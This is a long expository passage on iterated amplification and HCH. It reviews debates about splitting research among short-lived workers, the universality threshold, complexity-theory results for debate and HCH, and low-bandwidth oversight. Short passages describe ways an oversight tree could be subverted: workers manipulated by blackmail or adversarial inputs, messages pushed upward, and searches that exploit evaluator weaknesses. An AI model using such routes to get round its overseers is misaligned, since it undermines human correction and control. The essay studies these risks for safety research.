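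Christiano accepted that Zhu might be right in some cases. Some problems might need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that a person has to manipulate intuitively, and a year's work on them might not divide into weeks. Zhu might also be right about *low-bandwidth oversight*, a version of the scheme that limits the risk of manipulation by showing each person only a very small input (less than 100 bits, or about a dozen letters of ordinary computer text). But Christiano didn't count brain uploading, with a week for each person, among these cases. A newcomer doesn't have to read all of the theory if other people are holding most of it.

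### When catching up takes the whole week

Vaniver doubted that research divides like this. In the same comments, Vaniver pointed out that someone searching for a solution often keeps track of where they are, where they have been, and what they thought at each point about where to go next. Vaniver called this a "wide" state, meaning that it is large and its parts bear on one another.

Sometimes the state of a task is easy to compress. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of requirements, keeps its whole state in one table, so a worker can update the table once and hand it to the next worker. Looking ahead in a board game is also easy to divide among workers if the lines of play are independent, because each worker only has to pass questions down the tree of possible moves and answers back up.

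Dividing a search among short-lived workers gets harder when a discovery in one branch should change how they search another. Vaniver imagined an improved AlphaGo that refined its intuition during a game as it considered different moves. Workers in one branch would then need to know what those in other branches were learning. Vaniver suspected that the creative scientific and engineering problems we care most about are like this. In that case, each scientist might spend their whole week understanding the work so far, then vanish without adding to it.

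Christiano replied that the amplified process doesn't have to be efficient, though he thinks the finished AI does. When Yudkowsky said that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, Christiano agreed and added that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost totally doomed. But the tree of workers only supplies training examples for the finished network. A wasteful tree may need more rounds of training, but he expected the pace to depend mostly on how well the network could learn new things. A worker who needed to know what people had found in another branch could have that entire branch run again. Christiano didn't think this would slow training, because only a few workers are really there at any time during training and the network supplies the other answers.

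This is a good reply to the complaint that the workers would repeat themselves, but it doesn't address the case where each of them spends the whole week reading, because then there is no progress to speed up. For that case, Christiano relied on the idea that many workers could collectively hold the state. "Of course it's an open question whether that works," he wrote, and he asked for examples of specific kinds of state that people couldn't compress. A single example that nobody managed to divide would support Vaniver's side more than the general suspicion does. The simplex table does little to support Christiano's side, since Vaniver had offered it as an easy case.

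### The infinite bureaucracy

Companies and government departments already divide hard problems among people who each see only a part. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks their record should make us very pessimistic. In a deliberately one-sided 2022 statement of his view, he renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Defenders of the tree tend to say that its members, unlike real bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and their organizations still go wrong.

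He attributes this to a shortage of good places to divide a problem. A division works if the people on one side can do their part without knowing much about the other side. Production lines and competitive markets have such divisions, but he argues that people find it hard to invent new ones. Anybody who could reliably invent them would make a lot of money, so people have presumably tried hard to do it.

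One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better contract than the two could together. He has seen the same thing with software, where a designer who can also write code does far better than a designer working with a programmer.

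A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until each knows a good deal about the others' work. For example, the best way to fix a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the algorithm, and it takes someone who knows about both to notice. The commenter thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

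Wentworth also thinks that some judgements are impossible to delegate. If you can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, you probably can't tell who could, so asking more people doesn't help. And if the person at the top describes the problem badly, nobody below can read that person's mind to find out what they meant. Even well-meaning workers could send the wrong things back up. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and instead argue persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. In a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones that people find hardest not to pass on.

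Wei Dai, who was fairly sceptical about HCH, thought that Wentworth relied too heavily on existing institutions. Unlike real employees, the copies in the tree share the same values and don't have to be paid. In the economic models Dai had studied, most of the inefficiency comes from people wanting different things. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where nearly everybody wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

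Another commenter supported Wentworth with a story from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely to be honest about their risks, but they spent hours every week negotiating what people could do. Most of the negotiation stopped once they began charging one dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They had needed a way to find out how much a risk mattered to the others, which good will alone didn't provide. Wei Dai accepted the point, but said that detailed, labour-intensive work isn't necessarily a problem if you have an infinite supply of free labour. He still wanted to know why shared values and free labour together wouldn't be enough.

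Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised two further differences. An organization has to teach its procedures to every employee, but developers could train one model to follow an elaborate procedure and every copy would know it. Wentworth accepted this difference but said that if so much depends on it, people should be testing it now, and he credited Ought with work roughly along these lines. Shah also said that after 100 rounds with two assistants per question, the system approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organization could. Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because it seemed to him that bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and that you could defend almost any idea by saying that things might change completely at a large enough scale.

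Shah and Wentworth each imagined a system made of copies of himself, and they expected different results. Shah thought the group would do far better than he would alone, provided the copies had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought his group would do all right, mainly because it would end up using few of the copies. He also suspected that most people think a bureaucracy of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

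Others argued that the failures would make the tree slow rather than incapable. One commenter suggested that the tree could devote more than 99 per cent of its effort to checking. The person at the top would pass the question on unchanged to something like a scientific community, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing each other's work. The "person" could even be a hand-picked team. Wentworth replied that you can't tell from the output whether such a system has missed an important question unless you already know the question. The commenter thought the team would probably notice what it needed to do, but conceded that the case was harder to make for a system that developers have to train, because such elaborate arrangements would take too many resources.

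The record of real organizations is good evidence that telling people to split up a problem doesn't ensure they will find a workable way to do it. It is weaker evidence about what is possible, since no organization has ever had identical staff, unlimited time and the chance to run a whole department again. Wentworth is much more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than about splitting up anything that involves the real world, so Hessian-free optimization and the relativity textbook are fairly favourable cases, though they look hard. But a system meant to handle nearly every kind of task will meet many less favourable ones, and Wentworth thinks a single sub-problem that people can't divide without missing something important could ruin the result.

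Ought has proposed ways to catch such mistakes. Workers could revise any part of the tree, even after someone has submitted an answer, and the system would flag everything that depended on the old version. A worker could also retrieve the entire tree as data and ask others to look for problems that nobody working inside it had noticed. However, each of them would again see only a small part. Ought expects this search to be difficult for much the same reasons as the original task, so workers who reason poorly together may also struggle to find out why.

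## Can enough time and enough copies take the place of insight?

Even if short-lived workers could share everything they knew, someone would still have to come up with the ideas. Defenders of iterated amplification hope that enough ordinary thinking can produce them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* bases this hope on the claim that difficult and creative insights all come from chains of smaller and easier ones. If that's right, a large enough system doesn't need any brilliant workers.

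### The universality threshold

Christiano thinks a reasoner below a certain level of ability eventually gets stuck, however long it keeps going, while one above that level can reach any conclusion, and being cleverer only gets it there sooner. According to Zhu's FAQ, he thinks chimpanzees fall below this *universality threshold* and most humans who are past some level of intelligence exceed it.

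The physicist David Deutsch has a related idea, which he calls the jump to universality. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he illustrates it with two calculating machines that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century. The first, the Difference Engine, printed mathematical tables, and its operator set it up by adjusting cogs. Babbage realized that punched cards could set the cogs instead. If the machine could also punch new cards and choose which one to read next, it could do any calculation that a human clerk could. So a fairly modest design change took the machine from one kind of calculation to all of them. Deutsch thinks people are universal too, in that we can in principle understand anything that has an explanation.

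Deutsch also argues that these jumps happen only in digital systems, because only they can correct their errors. Long chains of thought need error correction too. If each step is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of having no mistakes, and a chain of 10,000 steps has almost no chance. Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*, which combines several answers into one more likely to be right. If eleven workers each have an 80 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 99 per cent of the time. But copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't remove a misconception they all share.

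The main reason to believe in a threshold is the comparison with chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls symbolic language a "zero-to-one" difference. Any educated human can learn a good deal about the history of life or the limits of space travel, and no chimpanzee can. However, IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence* describes experiments in which chimpanzees reconsidered where food was after learning that an earlier clue was unreliable, and quotes the view that the difference between them and us "isn't a categorical leap". The two views are compatible, because chimpanzees may have weaker versions of many human abilities and still be unable to build on one another's conclusions, just as the Difference Engine had most of the parts of a universal machine but was not one.

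If there is a threshold, humans are probably not far above it, because if it were much lower, an earlier species would have crossed it and started accumulating knowledge before we did. But this makes it harder to be sure that everyone is above it. *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that the only concepts nobody can fully grasp are those too large for working memory, and that pen and paper or a laptop can get around this. A sceptic asked whether that was true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and finally asked at what score it becomes true and why ten points less wouldn't be enough. A threshold doesn't have to be a line on an IQ test, but the question is fair, particularly since Yudkowsky understood the workers in Christiano's scheme to be less intelligent than the average person.

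Two universal reasoners can also differ enormously in practice. *Are human brains universal* points out that an AI with enough computing power could learn a huge number of fields at once and see connections between them that no single person could. Even if a human could eventually reach the same conclusions, they might come too late to be useful.

### Two billion years for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles reported a proof in 1994, some 350 years after Fermat's time, as the University of Oxford (2017) recalled when introducing one of his lectures. Zhu's FAQ considers a person with an IQ of 120 who knows no mathematics beyond arithmetic. It might seem that this person could never prove the theorem, but the FAQ estimates that they could do it in

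2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years of reflection.

The calculation makes most sense in steps of 20 IQ points. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 could find a proof in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic, and someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to match one year of the first person's progress. If the same ratio holds between 160 and 140, and between 140 and 120, someone with an IQ of 120 would need a million times as long as the person with an IQ of 180.

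The first figure is roughly how long it took mathematicians to get from ancient Greek geometry to Wiles's proof, but many of them were working at the same time. If 1,000 mathematicians had worked throughout the 350 years after Fermat, they would have done 350,000 years of work in total. Starting from that figure, the estimate rises to 350 billion years. That is probably too high, because most of what mathematicians did in those centuries had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

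The factors of 100 are even less certain. Replacing each with 10 lowers the total to 2 million years, and replacing each with 1,000 raises it to 2 trillion. We can't use IQ tests to choose the right factor, because they rank people against one another and don't measure how much anyone discovers in a year.

Zhu's estimate assumes that each step of the ladder has some finite exchange rate, however bad. If there is a discovery that a person with an IQ of 160 makes in a year and a person with an IQ of 140 would never make, the multiplication has no answer. Splitting one large gap into three smaller ones makes this assumption easier to accept, but doesn't give any evidence for it.

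The calculation also sets no lower limit on intelligence. With the same factor of 100, a person with an IQ of 60 would find a proof in 2 quadrillion years, and a chimpanzee would presumably find one some steps later. Christiano thinks a chimpanzee never would. So there must be a level of intelligence below which no amount of time is enough, and the arithmetic gives us no reason to think that this level is below an IQ of 120.

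Two billion years is about 730 billion days, a total that iterated amplification can easily reach on paper. If each person consults two assistants and every round of training copies perfectly, the model imitates more than that many one-day workers after 40 rounds. With ten assistants each, it takes 13 rounds, but the longest line of thought may then last only 13 days.

Fermat's theorem is a favourable test in another way, because proving it requires no observations. Nobody could work out the strength of a new alloy or the result of a drug trial just by thinking for two billion years. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that a group of limited workers will never be able to solve some problems, including some that individual humans can, because the group lacks knowledge or expertise. He hopes the finished system will learn to get what it needs from its surroundings,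 including human experts.

### Running a program and finding one

The FAQ calls a reasoner universal if it can carry out any computer program by thinking. This is a low standard. An ordinary laptop with enough memory meets it, and an ant's brain possibly does too. But a laptop that meets it still can't prove theorems without software.

A program can prove Fermat's Last Theorem almost instantly if it ignores its input and prints a proof that its author stored in it. Any universal machine can run this program, but nobody could write it before Wiles found a proof.

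A patient person could also find a proof of Fermat's theorem without any insight, by writing down every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking whether each is a valid formal proof. The search would eventually end, because such a proof exists. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and any formal proof of the theorem would be far longer than 1,000 symbols. At one string a second, the person could check only about 6 × 10¹⁶ strings in two billion years.

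Anybody who can follow the rules can reach any conclusion that has a formal proof, given enough time, so this ability tells us very little about them. Zhu's estimate depends on a much stronger claim, that people who keep thinking will find routes enormously shorter than exhaustive search. The history of mathematics supports this claim to some extent, since human beings did find the proof. But finding it took a whole civilization, and the people who contributed most were exceptional.

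In his version of universality, Christiano imagines an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and asks whether enough copies could form arbitrarily smart groups or would get stuck. If they wouldn't get stuck, people could record the responses in a table and get arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by looking things up in it enough times, and no entry would have to contain a great idea. Christiano calls such a set of simple questions a "core" for reasoning. If amplification works well, he thinks it is about equally likely to use a core that people understand or a messy one learned from humans.

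He considers finding a small core an important open problem, and thinks it would take a better understanding of intelligence. Until somebody finds one, the table illustrates what universality would mean but doesn't show that humans have it.

### One person forever, or a crowd for a day

Yudkowsky doubts that more thinking always helps. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines a neural network that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Engineers could train a second network to predict the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the first network from that state, and repeat the process. This closely resembles amplification and distillation. But if the original network stops improving after a while, repeating the process won't help, because the network's only measure of a move is its own evaluation. AlphaGo doesn't have this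 problem, since the rules of Go determine who has won.

Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if whatever we amplify could become very smart given unlimited time. Christiano accepted that amplification can't outdo a human with unlimited time, but added that he expected people, even those with only a short time each, to converge eventually on "good enough answers to the questions we face". That is more modest and more plausible than expecting them to reach every possible conclusion.

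Cotra, Shah and Wentworth disagreed about how to approach the separate question of whether the tree could even match a human with unlimited time. The argument began with Wentworth's example of the business owner who needs a contract. Shah suggested that an owner who could study law for a year might write as good a contract as an expert, and that iterated amplification offers hope of getting the same benefit. Wentworth objected that HCH adds people but doesn't give anyone more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. He finds it easier to ask first what a human could achieve by thinking for a long time, then whether HCH would get the same benefits, and then whether iterated amplification would get the same benefits as HCH.

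Wentworth saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything like this, and wanted to know where the idea came from. Cotra explained it with the example of buying a house. With plenty of time, she would visit every neighbourhood in every city that interested her and judge each one on safety, price and so on. With many copies of herself, she could send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the reports, and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

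Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 20 features to check in each neighbourhood, which makes 120,000 checks. At an hour each, they would take one person about 60 years of full-time work, while the clones could do them all in an hour. A knockout contest between the 6,000 neighbourhoods would then take 13 rounds. This works because the checks are independent and Cotra already knows what she wants to check. A person who spent years visiting neighbourhoods might find out that they had been looking for the wrong things, which a clone who spent an hour measuring prices in one place probably wouldn't.

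Wentworth took the example to mean that HCH simply assumes that problems can be split up. Cotra agreed, at least for the problem of judging an AI's proposed action. Shah added that the comparison with a long-lived human doesn't have to be literally true. He thought the argument for safety only needs a large team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert. Wentworth found this clearer, because the original comparison suggests a similarity in structure that isn't there, since nobody in HCH thinks for a long time.

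Christiano joined the discussion and said that if all goes well, you can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time, but "we don't know if all will go well". He also wasn't sure what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years, and saw HCH as one way to make the idea precise. So he and Wentworth both accepted that somebody has to show that the tree gets the benefits of long reflection, but they disagreed about how likely it was to get them.

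### What complexity theory says

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. It offers a way to ask how much more a limited person could do by consulting powerful AI systems.

The most basic class is P, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps proportional to some polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*). One example is checking whether two numbers have a common factor. For 100-digit numbers, Euclid's algorithm does this in at most 500 divisions, while trying every possible factor could take around 10¹⁰⁰.

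*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses such classes to analyse a different scheme, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The paper replaces the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. If the algorithm works alone, it can solve the problems in P. If it judges a proposed answer, it can handle NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check. If it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

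Counting prime numbers shows how a judge with very limited abilities can settle a much larger question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are really six. Bob says she is wrong, so she has to divide her total between 1–8 and 9–16. She correctly claims four for the first half, but claims three for the second, which has only two. Bob challenges the second figure. She then claims one for 9–12 and two for 13–16, and Bob challenges the count for 13–16. She claims one for 13–14 and one for 15–16. Bob challenges the count for 15–16, so she has to say which of the two numbers is prime. She picks 15, and the judge shows that she is wrong by dividing it by 3.

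The judge has checked one number and hasn't counted anything. For the primes up to a trillion, this would take 40 such divisions of the range. Alice does best by giving the right total at the start, because Bob then has no winning challenge. But the judge's verdict is reliable only if Bob is good enough to find a lie.

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on how much computing the two sides need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) considers the human judge's time instead. It proves that if a debate can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to look at only a tiny part of what the debaters wrote, which grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem. Making the problem a thousand times larger therefore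 adds only a fixed amount to the judge's work.

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same kind of analysis to HCH. Each class in the table contains all of those above it.

| Class | What it contains | Idealized scheme that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Imitating one human |
| NP | Problems with solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time | Judging a single answer |
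| PSPACE | Problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems that a computer can solve in exponential time | Plain HCH |
| R | Problems that some program always answers correctly before stopping | Strong HCH |

Hubinger's proofs have the workers act out a computer program one step at a time. In his first proof, for plain HCH, each worker received the computer's entire memory, worked out one step and passed the result on. The memory had to fit in a message that one person could read, so he could only show that the tree reached PSPACE. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, the workers ask about one memory cell at a time. To find a cell's contents after a trillion steps, a worker asks what the machine was doing one step earlier and what was in the relevant cell then. Only the step number and cell number have to fit in the message, and a trillion has just 13 digits.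 In strong HCH, pointers allow the memory itself to be as large as necessary, so the workers can run any program that is certain to stop.

These trees are extremely large. In the proof for plain HCH, each question about a later step leads to at least two questions about the step before, so a program that runs for only 100 steps produces more than 10³⁰ questions, nearly all of them repeats. The trained model is supposed to avoid expanding the tree by answering each question directly.

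Hubinger's argument requires strong assumptions. He supposes that the human can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and can consult the model whenever they like during training. He also supposes that the model can be as powerful as necessary, and that training finds the best possible model, which answers every question exactly as the human would with its help. Real people fit the first assumption badly. They can solve small puzzles from a class that is hard in general, and they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

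One commenter on Hubinger's proofs objected to the last assumption. If no machine we can build solves problems outside P, then no real model can be the perfect one in the proofs, and arguments that the perfect model is safe don't apply to real models. Hubinger largely agreed and said people would need guarantees that also cover imperfect models. Shah also didn't think the theorems applied directly to reality, but he found them worthwhile as a check because he has more faith in a method that would work under ideal conditions than in one that might fail even then.

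The most important assumption for the question of insight is that the human follows a suitable strategy. In the proof for strong HCH, this means carrying out a program that solves the problem, but the theorem does not include a method for writing such a program.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The work of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a good test of whether slow, explicit steps can replace insight. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to explain where they came from. He credited them to his family goddess and described visions of scrolls covered in mathematics. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims.

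*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a famous story about Ramanujan. A friend read him a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find that house's number and the number of houses on the street. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It solved the puzzle for every possible length of street. He said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

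A crowd of workers could easily answer the puzzle as the friend asked it. A little algebra turns the condition into x² = n(n + 1)/2. There are only 451 possible values of n, so 451 workers could each test one, and the worker with n = 288 would find that x = 204.

The general solution takes more. Ramanujan's approach works with the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

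If we cut this off at later and later points, we get 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a street, with 2n + 1 on the top and 2x on the bottom. So 577/408 gives 288 houses and house 204.

Workers who had never heard of continued fractions could find a general rule from examples instead. Suppose they test every street of up to 300 houses and find that the values of x that work are 1, 6, 35 and 204. One worker might guess that each value is a fixed multiple of the last one minus a fixed multiple of the one before that. The only multiples that fit are 6 and 1, since 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 and 6 × 35 − 6 = 204. The rule predicts that the next value is 1,189, which they can confirm with a street of 1,681 houses. Another worker can then try to prove the rule with algebra.

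The workers in this process solve the same class of problems as Ramanujan did, though none of them has a flash of insight like his. But somebody had to think of trying that kind of rule. This puzzle is also easy compared with most of Ramanujan's work, where a worker might not know what to tabulate.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that explicit reasoning is good enough to check Ramanujan's results, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions that led him to them. It notes that no mathematician since seems to have thought the same way. In reply, one commenter suggested that HCH would have to take apart an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way. The commenter thought this was plausible but might take an extremely large amount of work, because it could require whole new theories.

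The tree can be as capable as Ramanujan without thinking like him if it reaches equally good results by any route, as the workers did with the street. Reproducing what lies behind an intuition matters more for overseeing another AI, because Christiano wants the overseer to know whatever that AI knows. He calls this property *ascription universality*.

### Guessing and judging

The workers on Ramanujan's street replaced insight with search, producing many candidates and keeping those that passed a test. This can work even when good ideas are very rare. If one candidate in a million is good, three million random attempts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good one. A large tree could easily make three million attempts.

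But then somebody has to recognize the good idea. Suppose the evaluator always accepts a good idea and wrongly accepts one bad idea in every thousand. If one of a million candidates is good, the evaluator will accept it along with about 1,000 bad ones, so about 99.9 per cent of the accepted ideas will be bad.

In mathematics, people can often get around this because a computer can check every line of a formal proof and reject any proof that is invalid. There is no such test for a transit system or an economic policy, which are among the jobs iterated amplification is meant for. A committee could recheck the 1,000 survivors. This helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first evaluator's, but copies of one person are likely to find the same bad ideas convincing. A powerful enough search may even find ideas that pass because they exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

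The search also takes far longer if only finished answers can be tested. Suppose a discovery takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step, and only one sequence works. There are 10²⁰ sequences to try. If an evaluator can tell after each step whether the option chosen was right, the search needs at most 200 judgements.

Nearly all of the reduction in search comes from judging unfinished work, which a proof checker can't do. A checker could have verified every line of Wiles's final proof, but it couldn't have identified years earlier which approach was worth pursuing. Ramanujan knew that the answer would be a continued fraction before he knew which one. To search as efficiently as Ramanujan, the workers would need someone who could recognise a promising half-formed idea, and that ability is a large part of what we mean by insight. They could try to split that judgement into smaller questions,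 but experts often can't say what their judgement is based on.

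## Which human abilities are lost when a task is split up?

People can't divide a judgement into subtasks if they can't say what it is based on. A native speaker of French may know at once that a sentence sounds wrong but be unable to list the smaller judgements behind that. When OpenAI announced iterated amplification, it assumed that a person who can't do or judge a whole task can still identify clear smaller components of any piece of it. If that assumption fails, a group of copies working on separate pieces may be unable to do a task that each copy could do alone.

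### The ceiling on repeated amplification

Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, a post he first published in 2016, gives a precise way to ask what the scheme can never do. He starts with the class 𝒜 of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. He writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to come up. A policy C is *reachable* from A if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜

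A = B₀, B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ = C

in which amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next one. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the empty policy, ∅, which never answers anything.

An obstruction, a line that amplification can't cross, stops such a chain. Suppose that amplifying a policy with a French vocabulary of fewer than 1,000 words always produces another policy with fewer than 1,000. Then a chain that starts below 1,000 words will stay there, however long it is.

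Shah noted in the comments that ⪰ ("at least as good as") looks like a partial order. Two policies can each be better than the other at something, and then neither counts as at least as good as the other. Another commenter suggested comparing policies by how happy we would be with them on average, but admitted that this standard is much weaker. A system could meet it in every round and still completely lose the ability to translate French.

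Christiano uses Ω for the limit that endless amplification of ∅ approaches. This limit closely resembles HCH and consists entirely of things H can do in a day with any tools except the assistant. Ω is a fixed point, so amplifying it again would change nothing, and whatever it can't do is out of reach. So if we can't find a way for copies of H to do a task together, as with the relativity textbook, we can't design an amplification procedure that does it either. Christiano made much the same point in *Towards formalizing universality*, where he wrote that the scheme's scalability seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

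The ceiling may be slightly less strict than this suggests. One commenter pointed out that amplifying a worse policy may sometimes give a better result than amplifying a better one, so a chain might get further by switching to a worse policy at some point. But nobody has a method for finding which worse policy would help.

### A function that can't be read in pieces

As an example of an obstruction, Christiano imagines that his brain encodes a random function, *f*. You give him a string of 0s and 1s, one digit per second, and he then tells you whether *f* of that string is 0 or 1. There is no other way to find out. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

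If N is 3, each copy of Christiano has time to hear any string of up to three digits. There are 14 such strings (two with one digit, four with two and eight with three), so the copies can learn the value of *f* for each of them. No copy can hear any of the 16 four-digit strings in full. One copy could hear 101 and another could hear 0, but because *f* is random, its values for those two strings don't help predict its value for 1010. The group can only guess, and on average it will get 8 of the 16 right, while one Christiano with four seconds per string would get all 16.

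More copies and more rounds of training don't help. An assistant that draws only on those 14 values gives H no information about a longer string, and H can't learn anything about such a string in three seconds, so the amplified policy still draws only on those 14 values. If the procedure lasts a day, the copies can handle strings of up to 86,400 digits, but they still can't handle longer ones.

Other functions split up easily. Suppose *f* is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For the string 1010, one copy can hear the first two digits and another the last two, and each reports 1. A third copy can then work out that the total is even without hearing any digits. Whether splitting loses anything depends on whether the answers for the parts determine the answer for the whole. Most human skills are presumably somewhere between these two functions.

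Christiano doesn't think that every such loss matters. If *f* is just noise, other noise can replace it. If *f* encodes what he values, he thinks the system could manage for a while with a few basics: people don't want anything terrible to happen, they want to stay in control, and they don't want their AI to fall behind its competitors. It could learn the details later by interacting with people. A commenter objected that computers think so fast that a crude idea of what counts as terrible could still be catastrophic. Christiano thinks the worst case is that *f* encodes how to act effectively, for example how to make accurate predictions, because a rival with *f* may outcompete a system without it.

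### What a translator can't hand over

Translation is Wei Dai's example of a useful skill of this kind. A person who has seen many English sentences with their French translations has built a model of how to translate one into the other. He argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the brain may hold the details of this model in the connections of a large neural network. The person can then use them only by looking at the kind of input the network learned from, which is a whole sentence and its context.

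Workers who each see only a word or two can't use that model. The French word *avocat*, for example, can mean a lawyer or an avocado. A worker who sees only this word can list both meanings and imagine sentences for each, but will give the same answer whatever the real text is.

Christiano sketched how other workers might put the pieces together. One worker goes through every way of dividing a French sentence into two phrases and asks others for the likely meanings of each phrase. For each pair of meanings, the worker then asks what they would mean together and how plausible that is. If one phrase could mean a lawyer or an avocado and the other means "is overripe", another worker can choose the avocado without seeing any French.

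Wei Dai had given Christiano a harder test, a subtly ambiguous sentence about how some of the undisciplined children in a class "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The full sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to make the first cut and nearly 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting until only single words are left. All of these ways draw on the same 210 phrases, and a trained model that could give the meaning of each phrase directly would save most of the work. Christiano's sketch produced one reading. He said the workers would have to go a lot deeper to find the other, in which undisciplined children generally tended not to be able to sit still. They might need to search a very large database for an unusual idiom, or consider nearby meanings that the writer could have confused with the literal one.

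This way of translating replaces the translator's skill with an explicit theory of language, so gaps in the theory become mistakes in the translation. Wei Dai asked what would happen if H had never heard of implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. If a teacher says that some of the children passed, we gather that others failed, although the sentence would also be true if everybody had passed. Translators rely on implicature all the time without needing a name for it, but workers who see only pieces of the task may need somebody to have explained it explicitly.

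Wei Dai also gave an example of a subtask that is harder to learn than the whole task. An ordinary model might learn from measurements to predict some property of a molecule. If H knows quantum mechanics, one of the subtasks would be to simulate the molecule, which seems much harder to learn. If H doesn't know quantum mechanics, the workers would have to invent it. Christiano replied that the workers only need to find whatever structure lets the ordinary model make its predictions, and they don't have to use quantum mechanics to do that. Sometimes this structure will be an opaque rule that happens to work, and people would then need a separate argument that the rule is safe to use.

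### The impoverished overseer

The obvious remedy is to show each worker the whole sentence or document. William Saunders calls such a worker a high-bandwidth overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). This person can look at as much of the input as they can get through in a period of 15 minutes to a day, and can use common sense and everything else they know.

But an input large enough to be informative is also large enough to contain something dangerous, such as a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or a human equivalent of the doctored images that fool image classifiers. A worker who fell for it might sabotage the work and pass the message on to others. If each worker in a tree of 1,111,111 had an independent one-in-a-million chance of meeting such an input, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one did.

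Christiano's answer is low-bandwidth oversight, with inputs so small that people can test whether any of them is an attack. He estimates that ten people could produce about 2 million test queries in a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, he suspects they would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would, making their queries equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random ones. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 100 million possible inputs and pretty unsafe with 10³⁰.

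Saunders calculated how much a worker could see within these limits. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million possible two-word phrases. It allows 10²⁸ possible seven-word phrases, which is close to the number that worries Christiano. If the input is a picture, the worker sees between 6 and 24 pixels in 16 shades of grey.

Christiano calls a person working under such a limit an "impoverished overseer". He accepts that translations will get worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest looking in a dictionary.

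The impoverished overseer is in much the same position as the copies who can hear only short strings. A table of responses could replace this person, so any of their knowledge that doesn't affect those responses is lost. The random function was a contrived example, but a strict limit on inputs, imposed deliberately, can create the same kind of obstruction. Relaxing the limit recovers some of this knowledge, but each extra word multiplies the number of inputs that someone has to check by 10,000.

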